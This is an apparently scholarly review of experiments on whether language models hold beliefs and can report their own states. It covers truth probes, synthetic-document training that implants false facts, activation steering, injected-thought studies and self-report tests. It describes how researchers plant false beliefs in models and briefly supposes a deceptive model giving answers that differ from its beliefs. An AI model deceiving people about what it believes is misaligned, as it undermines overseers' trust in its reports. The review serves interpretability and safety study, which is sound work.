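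Even a model that aims at the truth may contradict itself because it learned from people who contradict each other. To distinguish such inherited contradictions from failures of rationality, Peter Hase, Hofweber and others trained a new model on partly artificial text whose consistency they controlled. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. But when the researchers tried to update the model's beliefs, the results fell far short of what probability theory requires.

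Coherent answers are not enough to show that a language model believes something. A good dictionary is coherent, and we can learn from it, but it doesn't believe anything. To show that a model differs from a dictionary, we need to know what the model does with its information.

### From activations to beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, which means some way for the model to mark a sentence as true or false and to use the mark in working out what to write. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from the model's activations. They build one as follows:

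1. They collect sentences that they know to be true or false.
2. They run each sentence through the model and record its activations at one layer of the network.
3. They train the classifier to sort these activations into "true" and "false".
4. They test it on activations from new sentences.

The probe's input is the model's activations, not the sentences. A common type of probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the sentence is true. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but if there were only two, we could plot each sentence as a point on paper, and training the probe would mean looking for a straight line with the true sentences on one side and the false ones on the other.

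For a representation to count as a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein require four things, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** what the probe reads should be mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the representation should be consistent, give the same verdict when we rephrase a sentence, and also work for sentences built with words like "and" and "not".
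- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it should work for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use:** the model should use the representation, as it would use a belief, to decide what to write.

Accuracy is a reasonable requirement even though beliefs can be false. Someone learning to interpret a foreign language also starts by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Uniformity is required partly for convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track the truth differently for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would find them hard to measure.

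A probe's accuracy alone is not enough to show that a model believes something. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that accurately told true sentences from false ones. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes were apparently detecting something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Collin Burns and colleagues had instead trained a probe to give consistent answers, and it also failed on negations. A probe could give consistent answers by tracking many properties besides truth, such as whether most people in the West believe a sentence.

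A probe that passed all these checks could still mislead us. Hofweber and colleagues point out that tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow doesn't know anything about them. Likewise, a researcher who can tell from a model's activations whether a sentence is true may be relying on information that plays no part in what the model does.

### Changing an activation

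Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it, as they did with the features for Texas. The test is fairly simple for grammar. After the word "People", a model should predict "are", and if we change its representation of the word from plural to singular, it should predict "is". Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark applied a similar test to truth. They asked models whether statements like "Paris is in France" were true or false, then altered the activations that seemed to represent truth. If the model's answers reliably get worse, that is evidence it was using those activations.

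But a model might use a representation only to answer questions about what is true. A believer should be able to use the information for other things, as Susie could by avoiding the poisoned soup or serving it to her enemies. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and asking whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Normally it should choose the umbrella. If we push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it should choose the newspaper, which gives some protection. If it chose the apple or wrote nonsense, we might only have damaged the model.

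Testing what a model believes without relying on its self-reports is difficult because we do not know enough about what determines a model's answers. True beliefs would help a deceptive model as well as an honest one, but the deceptive model would use them to give different answers.

Budding sets a lower standard, which is tacit knowledge as Davies defines it. To know a rule tacitly, a system must contain a structure that the rule describes and that helps cause its answers. Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge, such as a fact that a program looks up in a database, and mere conformity to a rule, as when a Danish schoolboy's speech fits a grammar he never learned.

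Budding's example of editing what a model knows is work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then mentioned the Brandenburg Gate when describing a walk to the tower. So the edit affected more than one sentence, as we would expect if it had changed something like a piece of knowledge. But tacit knowledge in Davies's sense can be isolated from most of what a system does. Even if Budding is right that language models have it, they may know some facts only tacitly, as English speakers know the tag rule.

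### Cakes at 450°F

A model that gives 350°F as the baking temperature for cakes may have been trained on thousands of texts that say so, and it is hard to tell which of its other answers depend on this fact. Researchers can more easily trace the effects of a false fact that they have taught the model themselves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore taught models such facts, including that cakes are usually baked at 450°F.

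They wrote a detailed description of a world where this was true and used a language model to generate textbooks, news articles and other documents from that world. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried putting the fact in a persuasive prompt, and also editing the model's weights directly with a more recent method than Meng's. They did this for 24 false facts, ranging from plausible claims about recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

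To see how widely the model used a fact, they gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The baking temperature affects the answers, although the model isn't asked for it. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Both the prompted model and the model trained on documents used most of the false facts. Direct editing did poorly, often getting one consequence of a fact right without making the model's answers consistent with each other. This makes the Eiffel Tower example weaker evidence that editing can give a model a belief.

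The prompted model did much worse when the researchers challenged it, often giving up the fact. They either told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, or had another model argue with it for four turns. The model trained on documents usually kept the fact, unless it contradicted basic knowledge. The researchers also taught false facts to Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it answers, and found that longer reasoning made little difference.

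A model that keeps asserting a claim when challenged is not just going along with the user. But believers should sometimes change their minds. A person who had learned about baking from one bad cookbook might well do so after four rounds of good objections. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training does not encourage models to criticise what they firmly believe. If so, some of this persistence may be a weakness of the models rather than a sign of belief. It would help to know whether the model changes its answer in response to strong evidence but not weak evidence.

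The researchers also trained probes on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, and these probes worked on other sets of simple statements too. The probes mostly classified the false facts as true and the real facts as false. They also did this for the prompted model, which often abandoned the same false facts when challenged. Perhaps that model represented them as true within the situation the prompt described. If so, a probe for truth can't by itself distinguish believing something from assuming it for the sake of a conversation.

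In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues taught 20 false and 20 true facts to Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model. They then trained probes on these facts and 20 others that the model already knew, leaving out one fact each time to test the probe. The probes classified most of the false facts as false, but failed on all the facts about events after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events. Even where a probe succeeded, the model may still have believed the fact, because the probe seemed to respond to how normal a statement was. The artificial documents used to teach the facts contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

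Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts and warn that the results may not hold for more capable models or for large systems of connected beliefs. The results were also mixed in at least one case, where the model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

### Belief on request

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any statement that appeared in a specially marked part of its prompt. For instance, they would state there that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then ask for the approximate elevation of Canada's capital. They counted an answer as belief only if the model relied on the false fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts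 that were not in the training, the original model, Qwen3-8B, did this 9% of the time. It did so 65% of the time after training on documents about 100 other facts, and 86% of the time after training on documents about 10,000.

They then looked for signs of disbelief inside the model, using a method that translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make more likely. When the original model processed a false statement from its prompt, words like "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the trained model, they came up about as rarely as for a true statement. This is better evidence than the answers alone, because a model could go along with a statement that it internally treats as false. However, training also made these words less common for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, so the method may have become somewhat worse at detecting disbelief in the trained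 model.

The trained model still gave way to repeated objections more readily than models that had learned a single fact from documents. Further training, which rewarded the model for using a fact without mentioning the prompt, made its behavior on several tests look more like belief. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may only have taught it not to mention where the fact came from. They use "belief" to mean that a model behaves as if it believed something.

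### Six ways to miss a bus

The documents about cakes stated the fact the model was supposed to learn. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tried to teach a belief without stating it. They took their hypothesis from Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist whose theory underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck thought that a person's basic beliefs about herself shape her immediate thoughts, what she notices, how she explains events and whether she tries to cope.

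The researchers generated short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who believed she was worthless, unlovable or incapable, or that she was worthy, lovable or capable. They trained ten models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on each belief separately, using about 343 reactions per belief. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

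They then gave the models a questionnaire of 96 situations written by clinicians, with six possible replies to each, one for each belief. The researchers counted the reply to which a model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its choice. They focused on five kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how the speaker would cope or why something had happened. Before training, the models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, as they would by chance. After training on that belief, they chose it 31% to 41% of the time.

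When a model chose a reply with the same tone as its trained belief, positive or negative, it chose the trained belief itself 46% to 52% of the time. If training had only changed the model's tone, we would expect 33%, since a model that had just become gloomier should choose the three negative beliefs equally often. The exception was "unlovable", where training raised choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable".

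Many of the replies in the questionnaire describe the speaker, so a critic could say that the models had only learned to choose different self-reports. Other tasks are more informative. The researchers gave some of the models multiple-choice questions about facts, with "I don't know" as an extra option. They then compared the versions trained on "incapable" and "capable" on questions that both answered correctly without that option. The incapable version gave "I don't know" between 2.7 and 5.6 times as much probability as the capable version did (20.3% against 3.6% in Qwen3-8B). "I don't know" is itself a self-report, and here probably a false one, but we would also expect someone who thought she was incapable to decline to answer. The incapable version was also more likely to give up after being told that an answer was wrong, and models trained on "worthless" were less likely to express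 a need of their own.

Wu and colleagues also measured how training changed a model's activations on 12 questions about immediate thoughts, then added this change to the activations of a model that had not been trained this way. The model's replies to the other kinds of question also moved towards the belief, by up to 30% to 60% of the shift that training produced. So one internal change helped to produce many different replies, much as Evans thought a single state should explain a speaker's understanding of many sentences.

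These results show that a small amount of training can have wide and fairly specific effects, but it is less clear that it gives a model a belief about itself. Training on a belief changed the model's judgements about two other people, Sam and Jordan, nearly as much as its judgements about itself, although someone who thinks she is incapable need not think that Jordan is. The researchers also measured how likely each reply was when they asked the model only to "say something". When they subtracted this baseline in Llama-3.1-8B, the shift fell from about 22 percentage points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of the shift therefore seems to have come from the model becoming more likely to give certain replies in any situation.

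Some of Beck's predictions also failed. Training on "unlovable" had no clear independent effect on behaviour, and models trained on positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often rather than less often. Wu and colleagues did not test the models in long conversations or with contrary evidence. They use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience.

### The model and its characters

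Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that knowing what a system is trained to do doesn't tell us how it does it. Our ancestors were selected for having descendants, yet people track the truth about many things. Similarly, a model might predict text well partly by keeping track of what is true, though Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim to have shown that any model does.

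Shanahan and two colleagues later suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. In one of their examples, a model plays twenty questions without settling on an object. If the user asks for the final answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, each consistent with its answers to the earlier questions. A person who did this would be making up the answer as she went along. On this view, the model produces what a character with certain beliefs would say, but does not have those beliefs.

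The experiments give this view some support. The prompted model used a false fact until someone told it to rely on common sense, much as an actor might drop a part. Wu and colleagues found that describing a character in the prompt reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 cases. They take this to show that the effects follow from the belief, however the model acquires it, but a critic could equally say that the effects follow from playing the character. In roles that the training had not used, the effect of training on the questionnaire fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size.

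Role play is a less convincing explanation when a belief stays the same in every role. An actor who plays a doctor has her own beliefs about medicine, which she uses when she gets ill. If a model treated 450°F as the right temperature in every role and task, and nothing inside it suggested disbelief, it would be hard to say what it believed instead. We could still call this simulation, but it would no longer contrast with belief as acting does. Also, a character can say that Paris is in France only because the model has that information and uses it. The role-play view is therefore more convincing for attitudes that change with the character, such as thinking oneself incapable, than for ordinary facts that every character relies on.

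Others may think that there is no fact about whether a model believes something. This is plausible for the model that calculated with the inverse cube law and then called it false. With further tests, we could describe in more detail when it does each, but we might never have a reason to say simply that it believes the law or that it doesn't. Schwitzgebel says the same about people who are in between believing and not believing. But we shouldn't generalise from this case to everything a model says. We don't conclude from the woman who keeps walking to her old kitchen bin that there is no fact about whether she believes that Paris is in France.

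### If a model passed every test

Suppose that a model's credences were coherent, that it used its information in every suitable task, and that changing the relevant activations changed its behaviour as a change of belief should. Hofweber and colleagues could still deny that it had beliefs if it had only learned to predict text. Imagine two models with identical weights, one trained partly with human rewards for truthful answers and the other only by pre-training. Both would pass the same tests, but on this view only the first might have beliefs.

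Herrmann and Levinstein compare a model's training with evolution. If our ancestors' perceptions acquired the function of being true because true perceptions helped them survive, a model's internal states could acquire that function because true ones helped predict text. Hofweber and colleagues answer that a false but simpler picture of the world might predict text just as well, and would then be fulfilling its function. But a false belief might also help an animal survive, and we would still call it a false belief, so their objection seems to count against animal beliefs too. Still, no experiment on a finished model could refute the objection.

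Another doubt is whether the model's states are about the world. Critics such as Emily Bender argue that a system that learns only from text learns how words go together but not what they mean. Tests of coherence can't resolve this doubt, because a system could manipulate meaningless symbols according to consistent rules. Evidence that the model uses its states can't resolve it either if the model uses them only to produce more text. Both *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* and *Are Language Models Rational?* leave this question aside. A model that used a camera to find an object and then moved it would provide better evidence, since its success would depend on the object and not only on how people write about it.

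Searle and Smithies hold that a believer must have the capacity for conscious thought, which no test of use or coherence detects. If they are right, a model could use a fact in every task we set it, and defend it against every objection, without believing it.

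## Do language models have anything like recognition from the inside?

The tests described so far avoid self-reports, which a model can learn to imitate from its training text. Its self-reports would be more useful if it produced them as Nagel's patient recognises a belief, from the inside. Asking the model whether its recognition is genuine would only give us another self-report. But we can say what a report from the inside would have to be like, and test for that. We can call a self-report grounded if it meets three conditions:

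- The state it describes helps to cause it, by a route inside the model and not through words the model has already written.
- If the state had been different, the report would have been different to match.
- It is more accurate than an observer could manage from the same behavioural evidence and general knowledge of language models.

A state can cause a report that doesn't match it. Smoke sets off an alarm, but the alarm makes the same noise for burnt toast as for a burning house. A report can also be true without being grounded in the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, because its developers trained it to say so. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, its account was probably ungrounded and partly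 false.

### Which sentence is better English?

Nagel's example was grammar, and researchers can now test language models on it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked whether a model's judgements about sentences draw on the same knowledge it uses to produce sentences.

A language model assigns a probability to any string of words. Take a pair like "John will go, won't he?" and "John will go, doesn't he?", which differ in one word. We can measure the model's preference between them directly, without asking it anything:

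direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

This is positive if the model is more likely to produce the first sentence. We can also ask the model which sentence is better English, tell it to answer "1" or "2", and compare the probabilities of those answers. Song and colleagues did this with eight wordings. When a question included both sentences, they asked it with the sentences in both orders, in case the model favoured whichever came first.

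A match between a model's answers and its direct preferences is not by itself evidence of privileged access, because most models have learned much the same English, so one model's answers would also match another's preferences. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether each model's answers predicted its own preferences better than they predicted another model's. They compared 21 openly available models, some of which differed only in the random numbers from which their training started.

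The models picked the grammatical sentence more often than chance by either method. But on the pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model's answers predicted its twin's preferences about as well as they predicted its own. The results were similar when the models chose the better next word in a text, even in random sequences of words, which had no right answer to make the models agree.

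The comparison with twins would not prove much by itself, because a model with perfect access to its own preferences would predict its twin's nearly as well if the two had almost the same preferences. But a model with perfect access should also have matched its own preferences closely, and these models did not.

A model can repeat what linguists say about grammar without recognising the rules it uses itself. It may have learned what to say about grammar from one part of its training text, and how to produce sentences from the rest.

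Song and colleagues admit that larger commercial models might do better. Nagel also required more than they tested, since "the first sentence is better" is a claim about English, not a self-report. Linguists trust such judgements from people because they assume speakers use the same grammar to judge a sentence as to produce one. That assumption seems to be largely false for these models.

### Predicting one's own answers

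An earlier experiment seemed to show that models do have an advantage over observers. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict facts about their own replies, such as the second character of their answer to a given question. They also trained other models on the same facts about each model's replies. According to Song and colleagues, each model predicted itself better than the others predicted it.

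Song and colleagues reply that the observers may have been too unlike the model they were observing. Your twin might guess what you will order in a restaurant better than an accountant who has studied all your receipts, without seeing into your mind. To rule out an advantage from similarity alone, the observer would have to be nearly identical to the model.

Even if the advantage is real, it may not involve any knowledge of the model's own states. The model could start working out its reply to the imagined question and then report the second character of that reply. This would be like answering "Do you think there will be a war?" by thinking about armies and treaties. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that such a simulation would give a model privileged access, but deny that the simulation would require the model to represent its own states.

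The failures that *Looking Inward* reports fit this explanation. Models did no better than a simple guess at predicting some properties of longer replies, which they probably could not simulate before answering. They had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. Training them to predict themselves also did not clearly improve their results on other tests of self-knowledge. So a model may be able to predict a short answer because it can produce that answer, and still know little about itself.

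Other researchers have asked models to report measurements of their own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues gave a model a series of sentences about everyday actions, some of them morally wrong, such as telling a baby that you hate her. They labelled each sentence according to a measurement of the model's activations, and the model learned from these examples to label new sentences. But the measurement was closely related to whether the action was wrong, so the model could have labelled the sentences by judging the actions. Singh and colleagues used another measurement of the model's activations, one with no such connection to what the sentences meant, and the model did hardly better than if it had always given the more common label.

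Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment explicitly about belief. They gave a model prompts that contradicted what it had learned in training, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. They measured how strongly the model internally represented each answer and sorted the measurements into three groups. The model then had to predict the group from examples. Llama 3 70B predicted correctly 46% of the time for the answer it had learned and 54% for the answer in the prompt.

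Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any further processing. The classifier had no access to the rest of the prompt, but it scored 50% and 55%. Perhaps the model changes its answer less readily for famous countries, in which case anyone could guess which beliefs are strong. The experiment therefore does not show that models know the strength of their beliefs in a way that an observer could not.

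### Elephants and temperature

A model's report about itself may depend on its internal state without being recognition from the inside. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe how it did so. The description included having "read the poem aloud several times", which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the model was imitating what human writers say about their work.

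Comșa and Shanahan also asked an older Gemini model about its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. At a low temperature, a model nearly always picks the most probable words, while at a high one it often picks unlikely ones. The model cannot look up the setting. They had it write a sentence about elephants and then report whether its temperature was high or low. At the low setting, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and reported a low temperature because the sentence was simple and factual. At the high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and correctly reported a high temperature.

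The model sometimes got the answer wrong, and the experiment was not designed to measure how often. Comșa and Shanahan still count a correct answer as a minimal case of introspection. The temperature affects the sentence, the model reasons about the sentence, and its conclusion leads to the report. The report therefore depends on the temperature, whereas the story about reading aloud did not depend on anything in this way.

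But anyone who read the two sentences could have drawn the same conclusion. The model is like the patient who accepts his therapist's diagnosis because it explains the girdle. Its report changes with the state, which is one of the conditions, but it doesn't meet the other two, so it is not grounded in the sense defined above.

Comșa and Shanahan would not be troubled by this, because they deliberately chose a definition that does not require privileged access. Their definition fits the view, supported by Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, that people often learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about others'. If that view is right, recognition from the inside may be rarer in people than Nagel thought, but it would still differ from what the model did.

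### Dispositions that nobody named

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in certain ways and then asked them to describe their behaviour. As Lindsey reports, one model learned to make risky choices and, when asked about its attitude to lotteries, described itself as risk-seeking. Another learned to write insecure code and could describe it as insecure.

Nobody had trained these models to describe themselves, so the descriptions must have come from what they learned by practising the behaviour. But Song and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training text may already have linked the behaviour with the description. For example, it may have contained insecure code next to comments admitting that the code was insecure. Training a model on insecure code could then make it more likely to write those comments too, even if it had no access to its own disposition.

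Dillon Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on randomly generated preferences. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, built on that work to test whether the reports have the right cause. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious pairings of a person with a product, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. A washing machine has five attributes, including noise and price, each with a hidden weight between −100 and 100. The training data contained only choices between two machines, not the weights.

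The researchers then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how heavily it had weighted each attribute. It could not see its earlier choices, and it could not guess the weights from common sense, because Gregor Samsa might by chance prefer noisy machines. The researchers used the model's choices to work out its actual weights, then compared these with the weights it reported.

Qwen3-32B, the largest model trained, learned to make good choices before it learned to report on them accurately. After 1,000 steps of training, the correlation between the weights behind its choices and the correct weights was 0.82, but the correlation between its choices and its reports was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The smaller models tested also learned to make good choices, but did not learn to report accurately in this experiment.

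This is good evidence that a model can follow a preference before it can report it. Atkinson and colleagues think that accurate reports appear once the model stores its preferences early enough in the network for existing mechanisms to put them into words. In support of this, they found that a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reported its preferences markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers than when they trained later layers too.

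To see whether choices and reports had a common cause, the researchers took the model from each of the two stages and taught it the preferences of 32 new characters separately, adding a small set of trainable weights for each character. They then estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to the choices and to the reports, and compared the two lists of contributions. A similarity of 1 would mean the same parts mattered in the same proportions, and 0 would mean the lists were unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that did not.

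They checked this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the effect on the other task returned. In the accurate models, they could restore a given share of the effect with 8 to 12 times fewer parts. An accurate report alone can't provide this kind of evidence, which bears on how the model produced the report.

These reports come closer to being grounded than any discussed so far. An observer could work out the weights by watching the model choose, as the researchers did, but could only guess without seeing any choices. However, the method distinguishes groups of models better than individual ones, because the similarity scores of the two groups overlap. An accurate model with a low score might be reaching its answers in some unrelated way. The researchers also tested only simple preferences, mostly in one family of models.

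The prompts told the model to imagine that it was Gregor Samsa or some other character. Another possible explanation of the result is that the model learned a fact about the character, such as that he likes quiet machines, and used it both to choose for him and to describe his preferences. The choice and the report would then have a common cause, but the report would express a learned fact about Gregor Samsa, like the fact that Paris is in France. Singh and colleagues similarly note that reports in the earlier experiment might come from stored knowledge and not from observing a decision as the model makes it. This matters less for the question of belief than it seems, because Nagel's speaker also recognises a rule that she has stored, and does not have to observe herself applying it.

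### Injected thoughts

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tried to control the state that a model was supposed to report. He asked Claude models to talk about a word such as "dust", recorded their activations, and subtracted their average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented dust. He then told a model that he could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on some trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the pattern to its activations on some trials and nothing on the others.

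He counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it detected a thought, named the right concept, and did not mention the concept before reporting the detection. The last requirement excludes cases in which the model learns of the injection by reading its own words. In one such case, the model denied detecting anything, said that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and only then remarked that this was odd.

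Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, succeeded about 20% of the time when he injected the pattern at the best strength and in the best place, about two-thirds of the way through the network. The publicly released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. To check whether the injection simply made the models more inclined to say "yes", Lindsey also injected patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no". The models did not say "yes" more often.

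After 100 trials without a false alarm, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3%. Even at that rate, if the model detects 20% of injections and injections happen on half the trials, a "yes" would raise the probability of an injection from 50% to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.03), or about 87%. A "no" would lower it only to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.97), or about 45%. After Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, one model answered that it detected no injected thought and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

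Correct reports meet the condition about causes better than the reports about temperature did, because Lindsey changed the activations himself and the model answered before it could read anything unusual in its own words. An observer who saw only the prompt could not have known which trials contained an injection. But even if the injected pattern caused the model to name the right concept, that may not show that the model recognised anything. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model to say "love" while asking what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and then finish with "love" only because the stimulation made that word likely.

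He therefore adds the condition that a model must represent that it has a state before it reports that state. He regards a model's answer when asked about injected thoughts as indirect evidence of this, since injecting "love" pushes the model towards saying "love" but not towards answering "yes". Bar-On might not require such a representation for an avowal, because she thinks an avowal can come directly from the state it expresses. Recognition in Nagel's sense seems to require more, because the patient must accept a description as fitting something he already believed.

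Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Nagel's example. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When he then asked whether it had meant to say this, it usually said it was an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for bread while it was reading the sentence, it more often said the word was intentional. Injecting a different concept did not have this effect, nor did injecting the right one only after the reply.

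The model apparently used an earlier state of the network to help determine whether the word was its own. Like the people in the choice-blindness experiments, it also invented reasons for a choice it had not made, explaining why bread had come to mind. So its answer depended on an internal state in the right way, but an experimenter could still make the answer false by altering that state.

### "Apple"

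Lindsey's experiment with injected thoughts has since worked in models from other developers, but later studies challenge his interpretation. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Among intelligible answers, Qwen3-235B detected 4% to 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 4% to 32%, depending on where in the network the researchers injected the concept. Neither model raised a false alarm in the trials without an injection, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

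The models were much worse at saying what the thought was about, naming the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer. Qwen's wrong answer was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models guessed common, concrete words, but if they had partly perceived the injected concept, we would expect their mistakes to be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliably detecting what it is.

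Two further experiments support them. Before asking the question, Lindsey had the model acknowledge his instructions by saying "Ok." When Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok" with the name of the injected concept, the models became much better at naming it but only slightly better at detecting the injection. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, the models named the concept correctly far less often. A continuing injection makes a model more likely to talk about the concept, so many of its correct answers may be like Lindsey's example of "love".

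On this account, the models are like the smoke alarm, because an injection causes the report but a different injection does not reliably lead to a different one. Lederman and Mahowald compare the models to people, who, on Nisbett and Wilson's view, may detect that something has happened in their minds and then make up an account of what it was.

Even the detections need careful controls. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the more favourable settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think some of the effect is genuine, because at the layers they considered reliable, Qwen reported its own injected thoughts more often than it made any of these other claims.

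Singh and colleagues argue that the models may be detecting something unusual in general rather than injections in particular. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had otherwise reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. These reports are not clearly mistakes, since telling someone he is obsessed with something is one way to put a thought into his head. But when the researchers let the models choose between "a manipulation of the text", "an injection" and "neither", the models still could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

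The models may still have access to their own states. A person may know that a tune is running through her head without knowing whether she heard it on the radio or just thought of it. Singh and colleagues accept that knowing one has a state is different from knowing where it came from. Their result shows that a correct "yes" in Lindsey's experiment does not establish that the model knows what has happened to its activations.

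They add that even a reliable detector would not need to represent its own states. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever they grew unusually large. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar and colleagues, reports an opposing argument that detection is the best test available, because a pattern for bread is not directly connected to the idea of having received an injection. This argument makes it unlikely that a push towards talking about bread explains the "yes", but it does not rule out the simple program, which would respond in the same way to patterns for bread and ocean.

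A model can also answer "no" when its middle layers show signs of detection. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which models denied detecting anything, and found that the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" by a ratio 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection. Later layers suppressed this signal. How much of it reaches the model's answer may depend on the wording of the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026), by Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, found that giving a model a document about introspection improved detection in one Qwen model but reduced the accuracy of Llama 70B from 75% to 38%. A report that depends so much on the surrounding text is a poor guide to whether the model has the state.

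None of these experiments tested whether a model could recognise a belief it already had. A model that notices an injected thought of bread has not recognised anything it held to be true. To test Nagel's idea more directly, researchers could teach a model something false about cakes and offer it several descriptions of what it believed, only one of them correct. They could then alter the state behind the belief and see whether the model accepted a different description. They would also have to show that the model was not just choosing the description that agreed with what it now took to be true about cakes.

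### What a model is ready to say

If a model can report only some of its states, it would help to know which ones. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a way to investigate this. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the concepts that a model's activations are "poised to verbalize". In mathematics, a Jacobian records how much each output changes when we slightly change each input. The lens measures how an activation affects what the model goes on to say, averaged over many contexts. If an activation tends to make the model more likely to say "Texas", whatever the conversation, the model would be ready to express that activation in that word.

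Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They compare it with the "global workspace", which some neuroscientists think explains why we are conscious of only a little of what our brains do. On this theory, most processing in the brain is automatic, but a small part of the information becomes available to many systems at once, so that we can talk about it, reason with it and use it for new purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a plan to go shopping, which we can describe and think about, with the brain's control of breathing. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, say in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Gurnee and colleagues found the reportable representations in a band of layers in the middle of the network.

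This bears on Stich's open question of why the states we can report are usually the ones that combine freely in reasoning. If the J-space really contains the representations that a model can both report and use flexibly, the two marks of belief go together in language models too. A fact about Texas might then be in the J-space, while the steps by which the model combines 6 and 9 might be outside it, like the tag rule, which English speakers can't report. Researchers could test this by checking whether representations outside the J-space also fail to influence unfamiliar tasks.

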